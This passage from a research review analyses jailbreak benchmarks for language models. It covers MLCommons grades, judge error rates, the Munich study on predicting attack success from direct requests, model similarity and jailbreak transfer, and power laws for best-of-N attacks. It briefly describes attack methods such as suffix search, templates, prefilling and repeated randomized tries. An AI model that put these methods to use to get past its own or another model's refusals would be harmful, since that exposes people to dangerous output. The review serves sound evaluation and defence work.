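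Attacks also narrowed the range of safety scores across hazards, from about 30 points to 13. The hazards that models handled best on plain requests were still generally the safest under attack, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two scores. But each extra point of baseline safety went with only about 0.4 extra points under attack, so the hazards with the best baselines also tended to fall furthest. The correlation between baseline and drop is 0.92, partly because the drop is calculated by subtracting the attacked score from the baseline. Without sexual content, the two correlations are 0.82 and 0.75. These figures are for hazards averaged over the 39 models, so we can't infer from them whether models with better baselines fall further than other models.

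Sexual content is an outlier even on the log-odds scale, where its change is 0.26, compared with 1.54 for hate. This may be because some developers train their models to allow sexual content, leaving fewer refusals for jailbreaks to overcome.

This outlier also shows a risk in using the Resilience Gap as a target. Goel and colleagues suggest that organisations set a maximum acceptable gap for each hazard before release, alongside objectives based on grades. Judged by the gap alone, the models would seem strongest on sexual content, although it had the lowest safety score both with and without jailbreaks.

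### Tactics

The change in safety depended much more on the tactic than on the hazard. Tactics 1 and 2 lowered average safety substantially, while Tactic 19 had almost no effect. Every tactic except Tactic 19 lowered at least one model's safety score by more than 30 points, but every tactic except Tactic 1 also raised at least one model's score above its level on plain requests. (The paper mistakenly describes these increases as "fewer non-violating responses", but an increase means more such responses.) Goel and colleagues suggest that a model may score higher under attack because it detects the jailbreak or because the altered prompt confuses it.

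Each of the 17 tactics numbered 2 to 18 lowered one model's safety by over 30 points and raised another's. Some of this variation could arise because some models are generally more resistant than others, but Tactic 2 provides evidence of a model-by-attack interaction. It was the second most damaging tactic overall, yet at least one model became safer under it. That model, like all the others, became less safe on average across the tactics, so Tactic 2 was less damaging than the average tactic for that model but more damaging than average for the 39 models together. That couldn't happen if the gap between any two tactics were the same for every model.

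No single baseline score can capture such an interaction, because the score is the same whichever tactic an attacker picks. Comparing the size of the interaction with the overall differences between models would require every model's score under every tactic, and MLCommons decided not to share grades for individual tactics in this release.

Goel and colleagues conclude that results "will depend critically on the choice of tactics". The average gap of 19.8 points weights every tactic equally, so if MLCommons had doubled the number of tactics and the new ones had no effect, the gap would have halved to 9.9 points without any change to the models. Using only Tactics 1 and 2 would have made it larger than 19.8. Goel and colleagues therefore recommend testing a broad range of tactics, chosen to represent how people attack models in practice. Until someone measures how often attackers use each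 tactic, the 19.8-point gap shows how far these models fall under this set of attacks, not how far they would fall in use.

They also propose counting how many answers change in each direction. A net drop of 20 points could mean that 20% of answers became violating and none became safe, or that 35% became violating and 15% became safe. They take more movement in both directions as a sign that safety and jailbreak resistance are more independent. But an inaccurate judge would produce the same movement by labelling some equally harmless answers differently.

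### How much of the gap could be judge error

According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, using one judge for both conditions gives a result that "isolates the impact of the attacks". This would be true only if the judge were equally accurate in both conditions, and MLCommons' figures indicate that it wasn't.

For its safety benchmark, MLCommons had used a group of judge models designed for tests in which most answers are harmless. Some of these models couldn't process prompts as long as certain jailbreaks. Goel and colleagues therefore switched to a single language model with written instructions. They compared five candidates on a set of 921 items with known correct labels, after applying all the attack techniques to the items. The chosen model labeled 17.1% of violating answers as safe and 29.7% of harmless answers as violating.

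The judge probably had a lower false-violating rate on plain requests. If it had made the same errors there, it would have flagged 29.7% of the 39 models' answers even if none were violating, but it flagged only 20.1%. Its false-violating rate on plain requests must therefore have averaged no more than about 20%, and no more than 7.7% for the three models with a Very Good baseline. Chance is unlikely to explain the mismatch unless fewer than about 90 of the 921 items were harmless.

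If the published error rates applied to the attacked answers, the earlier formula for judge error gives a true violation rate under attack of (39.9 − 29.7) / (82.9 − 29.7), or about 19%, instead of the reported 39.9%. The true baseline depends on the judge's false-violating rate on plain requests, which MLCommons did not publish. The table gives the baseline for several possible values of that rate, assuming that the judge missed 17.1% of violating answers in both conditions.

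| Assumed false-violating rate on plain requests (%) | True violation rate at baseline (%) | True drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.3 | −5.0 |
| 5 | 19.4 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 13.9 | 5.4 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 11.7 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 19.1 |

On these assumptions, the true average drop could be almost as large as the reported one, or it could be zero. All 39 models scored lower under attack, but this doesn't prove a real drop, because a judge that raised more false alarms on attacked answers could lower every score.

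However, these figures are not corrected results, and there are good reasons to doubt that 29.7% was the right rate for the attacked answers. The 921 items may have been harder to classify than the answers in the benchmark itself. The rate also cannot have applied to every model or tactic. At least two models had a Good grade under attack, so the judge flagged less than 23.1% of their answers, harmful ones included. Under Tactic 19, which barely changed average safety, the judge flagged only about 20%. If the judge's false-violating rate was 20% under attack and 10% on plain requests, the true drop was 17.8 points, close to the published figure. To settle the question, people would need to label a sample of answers from both conditions.

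Judge errors like those described in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also weaken the inference from Tactic 2, though only a large error specific to one model could account for the whole result.

Goel and colleagues accept that the judge is less accurate than a finished benchmark would need, but argue that it is consistent enough to support grades because the grading system compensates for noise. Comparison with a reference model can offset errors that affect all models equally, but not extra false alarms on answers given under attack. Those would lower jailbreak grades, because the limits for grades with and without jailbreaks are the same multiples of the reference model's baseline rate.

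The choice of judge could have changed the headline result. When choosing one, Goel and colleagues prioritized catching violating answers over avoiding false alarms. Another candidate judge missed 38.6% of violating answers but flagged only 12.9% of harmless ones. If 19% of the attacked answers were truly violating, using that judge would have given a rate of about 22%, compared with the 40% reported using the chosen judge. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) found that the vulnerability scores from automated testing tools can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. MLCommons lists the judge's error rates as a limitation of the benchmark, saying they are not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions.

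### Five models that also read images

The benchmark also tested five vision-language models, which take text and images as input. It tested them with 400 prompts, made by pairing each of 200 images with two short texts. In one example, a picture of a bleach container accompanies a question about whether to drink it, and neither is harmful by itself.

Average safety fell 25.27 points under attack, from 83.25% to 57.98%. Three models fell by one grade and two kept their grade, and one of the five was safer under attack than at baseline. The test used only two tactics, and their results differed widely. One produced a violating answer every time on one model and never on another, with the other three spread widely in between. The other tactic lowered the safety of all five models by between 3 and 20 points. A tester who used only the second tactic would have concluded that the models differed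 little in how far they fell.

The judge for these models read a human-written description of each image instead of the image. On unaltered prompts, it labeled 5.5% of violating answers as safe and 9.0% of harmless answers as violating. Goel and colleagues give no error rates for this judge on attacked prompts, so its effect on the drop is also unknown.

### Later versions

MLCommons released version 0.7 in February 2026 without any new scores, describing it as "not a Benchmark release" (MLCommons, 2026). Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* that they had not yet analysed the judge's reliability separately for each type of attack. An overall accuracy figure could hide attacks on which the judge did especially badly, so they considered the results too unreliable for strong claims about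 the models' robustness. They wrote that publishing a comparison of models under those conditions would risk misleading readers.

Version 0.7 instead classifies single-message attacks by how they work. Its four main groups cover reworded requests, encodings, open attempts to override the rules (including role-play), and the arrangement of instructions within a prompt. Each attack prompt belongs to exactly one category at the lowest level, so testers can sample the mechanisms evenly and report results for each. Maple and colleagues warn that without such a system, an apparent improvement in robustness may reflect only a change in the attacks.

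Version 1.0, described earlier, had an average gap of 7.57 points, less than half that of version 0.5. But the two versions used different models, attacks and requests, so the smaller gap is not evidence that open models have become harder to jailbreak.

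## The Munich study: direct requests as a predictor for 33 open models

The strongest evidence that baseline safety predicts safety under attack comes from a group at the Technical University of Munich. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) compares each model's score on plain requests with its score under a heavy attack, whereas MLCommons published averages and counts of grades. The group wanted to know whether a developer could run a quick test instead of the attack.

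### Six attacks and three cheap tests

The attack combined six published methods.

| Method | How it works | Inputs per request |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Searches for a suffix using the model's weights | 250 |
| AmpleGCG | Uses a separate model trained to write suffixes | 200 |
| Human jailbreaks | Inserts the request into handwritten templates | 112 |
| AutoDAN | Starts from templates and keeps altering the best ones | 100 |
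| BEAST | Builds a suffix one token at a time | 40 |
| PAIR | Has another language model rewrite the request after seeing each answer | 25 |

Together these methods produce 727 inputs for each harmful request. Beyer and colleagues tested 33 open models on 300 requests from AdvBench, a public collection, for a total of about 7.2 million attempts. An attempt succeeded if two judge models both flagged the answer as harmful. A model's attacked ASR is the share of the 300 requests for which at least one of the 727 inputs succeeded.

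They compared this result with three tests that take little compute. The first sends each request unchanged and takes one answer, which gives the direct ASR. The second, prefilling, starts the model's answer with a few agreeable words and lets the model continue. The third, an embedding-space attack, keeps the text the same but adjusts the numbers that represent it inside the model. Nobody can do this through a chat window, but it is fast on an open model.

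The full attack took an average of 1,731 seconds per request on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, while a direct request took about one second. For 300 requests, that is 144 hours compared with five minutes.

### An accurate order without accurate sizes

Across six model families, ranking the models by direct ASR gave almost the same order as ranking them by the full attack, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.94. Rankings from the other two tests matched the full attack less closely, at 0.79 and 0.90, although both tests broke far more models than direct requests did.

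Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, is easier to interpret because it depends on how many pairs of models two measures put in the same order. Direct requests had a tau of 0.83. If no models tied, the two measures put about 92% of pairs in the same order, compared with 81% and 87% for the other tests. A buyer choosing between two of these models by counting their failures on plain requests would pick the weaker one about one time in twelve.

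However, a straight line fitted the same data poorly. Direct ASR was generally below 5%, except for models whose ASR under attack was close to 100%. The paper's abstract gives a linear correlation of 0.87 alongside the rank correlation of 0.94, but Beyer and colleagues describe the linear correlation for direct requests as small, so the 0.87 must be for something else.

Five invented models show how the order can be right when the line is wrong.

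| Model | Direct ASR (%) | Attacked ASR (%) | Drop in safety (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.3 | 20 | 19.7 |
| G | 1 | 45 | 44 |
| H | 2 | 70 | 68 |
| I | 4 | 90 | 86 |
| J | 30 | 100 | 70 |

The rank correlation between direct and attacked ASR is 1, but the linear correlation is only 0.68. From F to I, direct ASR rises by less than 4 points and attacked ASR by 70, while from I to J, direct ASR rises by 26 points and attacked ASR by 10. Knowing that a sixth model has a direct ASR of 3% is enough to place it between H and I, but estimating its attacked ASR also requires results from running the full attack on other models.

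The Munich study clearly answers the first of the three questions, about the order of the models, at least for this attack, but it gives no way to estimate a model's safety under attack from its baseline. A curve might predict this better than a straight line, but the study does not report one, and a curve fitted to these 727 inputs would not apply to a different attack set. Maple and colleagues call baseline safety and jailbreak robustness "related but separate system properties", which is consistent with a close match in order and a poor match in size.

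The result also helps answer the third question, how large the drop is. If a model fails fewer than 5% of plain requests, its drop is within 5 points of its attacked ASR. Among such models, a test that predicts their order under attack must also predict the order of their drops fairly well, and models with better baselines drop less. MLCommons' hazards showed the opposite pattern because its attacks narrowed the spread of scores, while the Munich attack widened small differences between models.

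### Failures too rare to count

A direct ASR close to zero is hard to measure. Suppose a model would fail 0.5% of all the plain requests a tester might choose. If the tester picks 50 at random, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.995^50, or 78%. With 300 requests, it is 22%. The table gives the chance of seeing no failures for other failure rates.

| True direct ASR | No failures in 50 requests (%) | In 300 requests (%) | In 1,000 requests (%) |
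|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 74 | 37 |
| 0.5% | 78 | 22 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 61 | 5 | under 0.1 |
| 2% | 36 | 0.2 | under 0.1 |

This error can hide which of two models fails more often. If their true failure rates are 0.5% and 1.5%, and their failures are independent, a test of 50 requests puts them in the right order only 45% of the time. They tie 44% of the time, usually at zero, and the worse model looks better 11% of the time. With 300 requests, the order is right about 85% of the time.

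Beyer and colleagues found the same effect in their data. With fewer than 50 requests, the embedding-space attack ranked the models better than direct requests did, because it produced enough failures to count. With 50 or more, direct requests ranked them better. Beyer and colleagues expect the number of requests needed to rise as models become more robust. A tester needs about 1,000 requests to see five failures if the true failure rate is 0.5%, and 10,000 if it is 0.05%.

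Some later tests are too small by this standard, including those by Niloy and Rahaman and by Neuwinger and colleagues. Several models in those tests had no direct failures, but even with no failures in 300 requests, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%. For the invented models above, a direct ASR between 0.3% and 1% could correspond to an attacked ASR between 20% and 45%.

Measuring how likely each refusal is, like testing more requests, could separate models that all score zero. The Munich group took a single answer to each request, using greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most likely next token. A refusal obtained this way may be nearly certain, or only slightly more likely than a harmful answer.

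Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) measured the difference directly in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*. For each of 100 plain harmful requests, they followed up to two of the most likely tokens at each of the first eight steps of the answer. A judge model then labelled the resulting openings as harmful or not, and they added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. They tested four small open models, none of which gave a harmful answer under greedy decoding. The probability of a harmful opening was 21.1% for Mistral-7B, 0.4% for each of two Qwen2.5 models and 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B.

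These hidden differences only partly predicted how the models behaved under attack. Kapoor and colleagues put 30 of the requests into 18 jailbreak templates and drew 100 answers from each combination. Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 76.7% of the requests, and the other three models did so for all of them. Llama was therefore the most robust, as the measure had predicted. But by this measure, Mistral had also seemed about 50 times as fragile as the Qwen models, and under the most damaging template the Qwen models had a higher probability of a harmful opening (91%) than Mistral (78%).

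Four models are too few to establish a rule, and eight tokens give a judge little text to assess. Mistral's score of zero also depends on the requests and the judge, since Niloy and Rahaman's judge rated 46% of a Mistral-7B model's direct answers as at least partly harmful.

### How far to trust the 0.94

Many of the 33 models are closely related. The paper lists 24 by name, so at least nine of the 33 must be checkpoints, copies saved at different points while Beyer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to resist attacks. The 24 named models come from only about a dozen base models, and six derive from Mistral 7B.

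Checkpoints from one training run are weak evidence about different models. If training gradually makes a model refuse more, both direct and attacked ASR will fall, so they will correlate with each other and with anything else that changes steadily during training. The result may still help a developer decide when to stop training. But one of the two training methods had only four checkpoints. For the other, the text reports that direct requests ranked the checkpoints clearly better than the other two tests did, while the graph's caption describes all three as similar.

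The checkpoints probably did not produce the rank correlation of 0.94, because the study analysed them separately from the comparison across families. The shared base models may have contributed to it. But even if the comparison contained the equivalent of only 12 independent models, the association would still be strong, with a rough 95% interval from 0.79 to 0.98.

The choice of models matters more. At least seven of the 24 named models had been trained to resist attacks. Outside developers had tuned others for chat, helpfulness or tool use, and some models were so weak that the attack succeeded on nearly every request. Almost any safety test could distinguish the most resistant models from the weakest. Buyers usually choose among models that were all trained to refuse, and direct requests may be a much less reliable way to rank those. In the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, where no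 model had a direct ASR above 13%, the rank correlation was only about 0.3. Their attack also involved translation, which the Munich group did not test, so the narrower range of models may not be the only reason for the lower correlation.

Direct and attacked ASR also came from the same 300 requests, which can strengthen the correlation in two ways. First, a model that answers a plain request will probably answer some disguised version of it too, so the direct failures reappear in the attacked score. This overlap is small for most of these models. If direct ASR is 3% and attacked ASR is 60%, it accounts for at most 3 of the 60 points. Second, AdvBench has been public for years, and researchers use its requests to train models to refuse. A model trained on those requests could do well on both measures without being as safe on other requests. Calculating direct ASR from half the requests and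 attacked ASR from the other half would remove the first problem but not the second.

The two measures also use the same two judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a later study that shares an author with the Munich study, checked these judges and two others against human labels. On sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four judges were on average only slightly better than chance, though these preselected answers were harder to judge than ordinary output. Averaging the judges' scores did not solve the problem, and on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

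False alarms matter more when one success among many tries is enough for an attack to count as successful. If the two Munich judges together wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, at random, they would record a false success on about half of all requests after 727 tries. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a method that sends many slightly altered copies of a request had the highest reported success rate in one comparison, but the lowest after correction for false alarms. If a model's writing style tends to trigger false alarms, its direct and attacked ASR could both be too high, which would overstate how closely the two measures agree. Requiring two judges to agree reduces this risk, but the Munich group did not check the ranking against human labels.

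Counting any success also combines six attacks into one result. One model might resist templates but fail against suffixes, another might do the reverse, and both could have the same attacked ASR. The rank correlation of 0.94 therefore doesn't show whether there was a large model-by-attack interaction. Averaging over attacks, as the MLCommons benchmark does, might also put the models in a different order. About two-thirds of the 727 inputs were suffixes, and none used encoding, translation or multi-turn conversation. A study without encoding attacks could not have found the contrast between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Wei and colleagues reported.

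Finally, Beyer and colleagues tested small models, nearly all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and warn that the result may not hold for larger ones. Refusal of plain requests is likely to be a weaker predictor for stronger models, because their baselines can all be too close to perfect to show which model will resist attack. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025), the target models showed hardly any harmful behaviour when given the plain requests alone, but under multi-turn attack Claude 4 Sonnet was by far the most resistant, reaching the highest harm score on only 2.86% of items.

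### Predicting from models that behave alike

If baseline refusal reflects a lasting trait of the model, other signs of that trait should also predict its safety under attack. In a May 2026 study of 79 models, Helm and colleagues tested one such sign, how similar a model's answers are to those of models already tested.

The Munich study sends the same prompts to every model and converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar content have similar numbers. It then calculates a distance between every pair of models and places the models on an eight-dimensional map that preserves these distances as closely as possible. It predicts a new model's attack success rate from the known rates of the models near it on the map.

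Harmless prompts also helped predict ASR. Helm and colleagues built one map from each of 11 categories of harmful prompt and one from a set of harmless prompts, then tested how well each map predicted ASR. The map from harmless prompts ranked near the middle of the harmful categories. Every map beat a guess based on the average of all models, and most beat a guess based on other models from the same provider.

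This suggests that susceptibility to jailbreaks is related to how a model answers in general, not only to how it responds to harmful requests. It also offers another explanation for the Munich result. Models from the same developer, or with similar training data, tend to be similar in style, baseline refusal and robustness. Baseline safety could therefore predict robustness because both depend on a model's developer and training data, even if improving one would not improve the other.

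The map is most useful when testing is very limited. The simplest alternative is to send the new model a few attack prompts and count how many succeed. The table compares the average error in the map's predicted ASR with the error from this count.

| Attack prompts sent | Map alone | Map and count combined |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 points better | 4.9 points better |
| 10 | 0.6 points worse | 2.2 points better |
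| 50 | 4.7 points worse | 0.2 points better |

With 50 prompts, the combined method did barely better than the count alone. The 0.94 score described earlier, for finding the most susceptible quarter of models, came from the combined method, and the map alone scored 0.87. These figures use the judge that looks for refusal phrases. With a language-model judge, the map alone still did slightly better than the count at 50 prompts (0.79 against 0.76) and much better at five (0.59 against 0.41).

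Helm and colleagues also tested one small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different system prompts of the kinds companies might use. Its ASR ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. Some of this range may come from the phrase-matching judge, since instructions about tone or format can change how a model words a refusal. But if even half of it is real, robustness depends on the system prompt as well as the model, and a baseline measured under one prompt may be a poor guide to the same model's behavior under another.

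### Which jailbreaks similar models share

Two models can have the same attack success rate but fail on different prompts. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied which prompts succeed in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts, and took ten answers to each from 20 open models with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters.

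They measured how similar two models were by comparing their internal activity. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly, then checked how much the two sets overlapped. They also measured how well a jailbreak's average strength on one model predicted whether it would succeed at least once in ten tries on the other.

No highly similar pair of models had low transfer, so jailbreaks that worked well on one model tended to work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs had high transfer too. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, similarity and transfer were more closely related.

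An experiment by Angell and colleagues supports a causal link. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixing in some of the imitator's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. In one of the three pairs of models, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the imitator worked better on the original after this training, even though the imitator had never been trained on the original's responses to harmful requests. They conclude that jailbreaks exploit something in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training.

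This is evidence that similar models share a pattern of weaknesses, but not that they are equally safe. The transfer measure depends only on whether the prompts are in the right order. If one model fails on half of the prompts and another on 5%, transfer between them can still be perfect, as long as the second model's failures are the strongest jailbreaks on the first. In terms of the earlier split of a results table, similar models should have similar interactions with the attacks. A tester could use one model's results to choose which attacks to try on its relatives, but would still have to measure how often they succeed.

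### Whether one attack predicts another

Kirch and colleagues trained probes, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity before it answers, to recognise successful jailbreaks. The probes often failed on an attack left out of training. To test this, they left out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn. Across three types of probe and five models, average accuracy on the missing attack ranged from 41% to 79%, where guessing would give 50%. Only Ministral 8B stayed above 70% with every type of probe. Kirch and colleagues describe it as having had no safety fine-tuning, and it was also the easiest to jailbreak, with 36% of attempts succeeding overall, compared with 5% to 12% for the other models. Perhaps attacks have more in common when there is less safety training to get around, but one model isn't enough to establish that.

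A probe can have low accuracy even when it recognises which prompts succeed. The probes were trained on data in which half of the attempts succeeded, but the test data for the attack left out of training seems to have included all 300 requests, whatever their outcomes. On Llama 3.2 3B, even the most effective attack succeeded only 14% of the time. A probe that predicted too many successes would have low accuracy there even if it gave the successful prompts the highest scores. Kirch and colleagues also accept that a universal feature could exist that their probes cannot find.

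Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, avoided the accuracy problem by measuring how often a successful jailbreak scores higher than a failed one, where guessing gives 0.5. They started with a score trained to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which it did well on plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B (0.936). When they put 100 harmful requests into jailbreak templates, 27 succeeded, but the successful ones usually scored lower than the failed ones (0.220). A filter based on this score, set to block about 5% of harmless prompts, stopped 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones.

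A measure can separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly and still be misleading about which attacks will work. This is probably because the model refuses the prompts it most clearly identifies as harmful, so most successful attacks are ones it identifies less clearly as harmful.

Luo and colleagues could predict whether an attack would succeed only by training a new classifier on the outcomes. Using the same internal activity, it scored 0.930 on the templates and 0.875 on a family of templates left out of training. On WildJailbreak, a separate collection of jailbreaks, the score was 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words in the prompt. They do not claim that success on one kind of attack predicts success on a very different kind. Their templates are more alike than the attacks in the earlier study, which ranged from role-play to altered spelling,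 so both results could be right.

Both studies are consistent with the Munich ranking. The probes predict which prompts will break a particular model, while Beyer and colleagues predicted which models would break on the most requests. One model can be weaker than another under almost every attack even if each attack works differently. But if the attacks do work differently, a developer can train a model to resist one without making it more resistant to the others, and a ranking based on six attacks may not hold for a seventh.

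## Why repeated attempts can reverse the order of models

An attacker who fails once can try again, so the safety drop depends on how many attempts a test allows. The Munich study counted a request as broken if any of 727 inputs worked, but another tester might stop after ten or try 10,000. As the number of attempts rises, the drop can grow much faster for one model than for another.

### Equal tries, unequal requests

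Suppose that each try at a request succeeds with probability *p* and that the tries are independent. The chance that all *N* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 1%, ten tries succeed 9.6% of the time, 100 tries 63% of the time and 500 tries 99.3% of the time.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that *N* tries count as *N* only if they are different attempts, which requires some randomness in the prompts, the model or its defences. Sending one prompt 100 times to a model that always picks the most likely token counts as one try. A tester can check for repeated attempts by counting how many different answers each request produced.

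The formula applies to one request, and *p* usually differs between requests. Suppose there are two more invented models. Model A fails on 1% of attempts at any request. Model B fails on half of the attempts at 5% of requests and never fails on the rest. The table gives the percentage of requests on which an attacker succeeds. In the last column, Model B fails on 0.1% of attempts at the other 95% of requests instead of never.

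| Tries per request | Model A | Model B | Model B with rare failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9 | 5.0 | 65.1 |

Model A looks safer on one try, but by the fifth it is slightly worse than Model B. After 100 tries, Model A has failed on 63% of requests and Model B on 5%. Model B's failures are concentrated on one request in 20, so more tries don't help once the attacker has broken those. Model A's failures are spread evenly across requests, which means each extra try could break any request that hasn't been broken yet.

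The average failure rate on one try therefore only sets limits on the failure rate after many tries. For a given average, an attacker breaks the most requests when all of them have the same *p*. With Model B's average of 2.5%, 100 tries would break about 92% of requests if every request failed 2.5% of the time, but only 2.5% if each request either always failed or never did. The drop caused by the extra tries could therefore be anything from zero to about 90 points.

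The last column shows that failures a test would probably miss can greatly increase the share of requests broken by repeated attempts. Adding the rare failures raises the one-try rate by only 0.1 points, but it raises the share of requests broken within 1,000 tries from 5% to 65%. A tester who sent each of the newly vulnerable requests 100 times would see no failure on about 90% of them.

### Growth curves from 2024

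*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured how attack success grows with the number of tries. The researchers sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 159 harmful requests to models that are now obsolete, and people reviewed the answers that a judge model had flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on one of the plain requests (0.6%), on 41% after 100 tries, and on 78% after 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed on none of the plain requests but on 50% after 10,000 tries.

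Many of these successes were partly luck. When Hughes and colleagues re-sent text prompts that had worked once, the models gave a harmful answer only about 30% of the time.

For most models, the growth roughly followed a power law:

−ln(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

When attacks succeed on most requests, −ln(ASR) is close to the share of requests on which they still fail. Under the law, this share then shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in tries. Claude's two rates give a *b* of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase roughly halves −ln(ASR).

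Two models with the same *b* can't reverse order, because the ratio between their curves stays constant. Hughes and colleagues found that *b* was similar for many models, which differed mainly in *a*. So reversals as sharp as the one between Models A and B may be uncommon, at least among models of that period under this attack. The similarity may also help explain why the Munich study could rank models so well from single answers. But *b* did vary between models. The attack's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 50% after 100 tries to 89% after 10,000, which implies a *b* of about 0.39.

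The power law is puzzling because, for any one request, the chance of surviving *N* tries falls exponentially, which is faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential fall for single requests on the 2024 data and traced the power law to the spread of *p* across requests.

After *N* tries, the attacker has probably broken most requests whose *p* is well above 1/*N*. Most of the remaining requests have a smaller *p*, so the curve at large budgets depends on how many requests have a *p* close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* only if the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1). When *b* is small, many requests have a tiny *p*, so the last ones take a very large number of tries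 to break.

Llama 3 8B was an exception because its ASR rose faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no group of nearly unbreakable requests to slow the rise.

The spread of *p* comes partly from the requests themselves. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many tries each one took, and for most pairs of models the two rankings had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8. For a model with an extra defence called circuit breaking, the correlations with other models were only 0.3 to 0.5. A different defence may therefore change which requests take many tries, as well as how many requests do.

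### Forecasting from 100 tries

If the spread of *p* determines the curve, a tester can measure the spread with a small budget and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that *p* follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *α* and *β*. The average of *p* is *α*/(*α* + *β*), but at large budgets the speed at which the unbroken share shrinks depends only on *α*. After measuring the ASR at *n* tries, a tester can forecast it at a larger number *N*:

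1 − ASR(*N*) = (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^*α*

For example, if 40% of requests survive 100 tries and *α* is 0.4, about 16% should survive 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested this on two models with three attacks and two judges. Their forecasts of the ASR after 1,000 tries, made from 100 tries per request, were wrong by 1.66 points on average. Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula for a single request instead gave an error of 12.04 points. That method fails because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 tries could never succeed. A request with a true *p* of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 tries, but less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

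Some requests may be unbreakable by a given attack, as most of Model B's are. Feng and colleagues extend their model to include a share of such requests, which makes the ASR level off below 100%. Sampling cannot prove that a request is unbreakable, because after 100 failed tries its true *p* could still be as high as about 3%.

Their data also include a reversal between two attacks rather than two models. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack was less successful than the other on the first try but had overtaken it by the 15th. After 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other. As with Models A and B, the order reversed because the attack that started ahead had its successes concentrated on fewer requests.

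### A trap model and a real reversal

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that there is no fixed power law. The paper uses a "trap model" from the physics of glass, in which a particle needs random jolts to escape from a hollow. Refusal corresponds to the hollow. Each request has its own barrier, each altered version of the request adds another barrier of random height, and the chance of a harmful answer falls exponentially as the total height rises.

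Averaging over the altered versions gives each request one effective barrier, equal to −ln(*p*). Biroli found that these barriers roughly follow a bell curve across requests. A bell curve has fewer extremely hard requests than a beta distribution, so the exponent should rise with the number of tries instead of staying constant. In an attack on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the measured exponent rose from 0.13 at 30 tries to 0.65 at 3,000.

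This matters for long-range forecasts. Biroli fitted the statistical model to results from up to 100 altered versions of each request, then predicted the share of 400 requests that would survive up to 10,000 tries on two Qwen models. With the stricter of two judges, the predictions were typically within 7% of the measured share, while the beta distribution used by Feng and colleagues gave errors of more than 50%. With the other judge, both methods were about equally accurate for one of the Qwen models up to about 300 tries.

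Biroli also offers an explanation for curves that rise faster than a power law. Any test has a limited number of requests. Once the attacker has succeeded on nearly all of them, the curve depends on the hardest one left, and the chance that the model has refused it every time falls exponentially with each attempt. Testing only 159 requests could partly explain Llama 3 8B's unusual curve.

Two real models changed order in the same experiments. With the stricter judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave a harmful answer on 0.3% of single tries, while Biroli's fitted parameters imply a rate above 1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After 10,000 tries, 5 of the 400 requests had still not drawn a harmful answer from the 3B model, compared with 25 for the 7B model. The 7B model resisted more requests over many tries because its barriers varied more from request to request. Biroli set the strength of the random alterations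 separately for each model, so the results compare pairings of model and attack and don't establish which model is safer in general.

If two models have the same typical barrier, the one whose barriers vary more across requests is weaker against an attacker with few tries and stronger against one with many. Whether a developer should want that variation depends on which requests are easy to break. A model that complies after a few tries on the most dangerous subjects is not safe just because it keeps refusing a large share of other requests.

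These results also depend on the judge. When humans checked answers from the 3B model, 79% of the stricter judge's flags were correct, compared with 14% of the more lenient judge's. On the 20 hardest requests, the more lenient judge flagged about 1.4% of answers, almost all of them wrongly. At that rate, it would count about 76% of such requests as broken after 100 tries.

### Harmful answers behind a refusal

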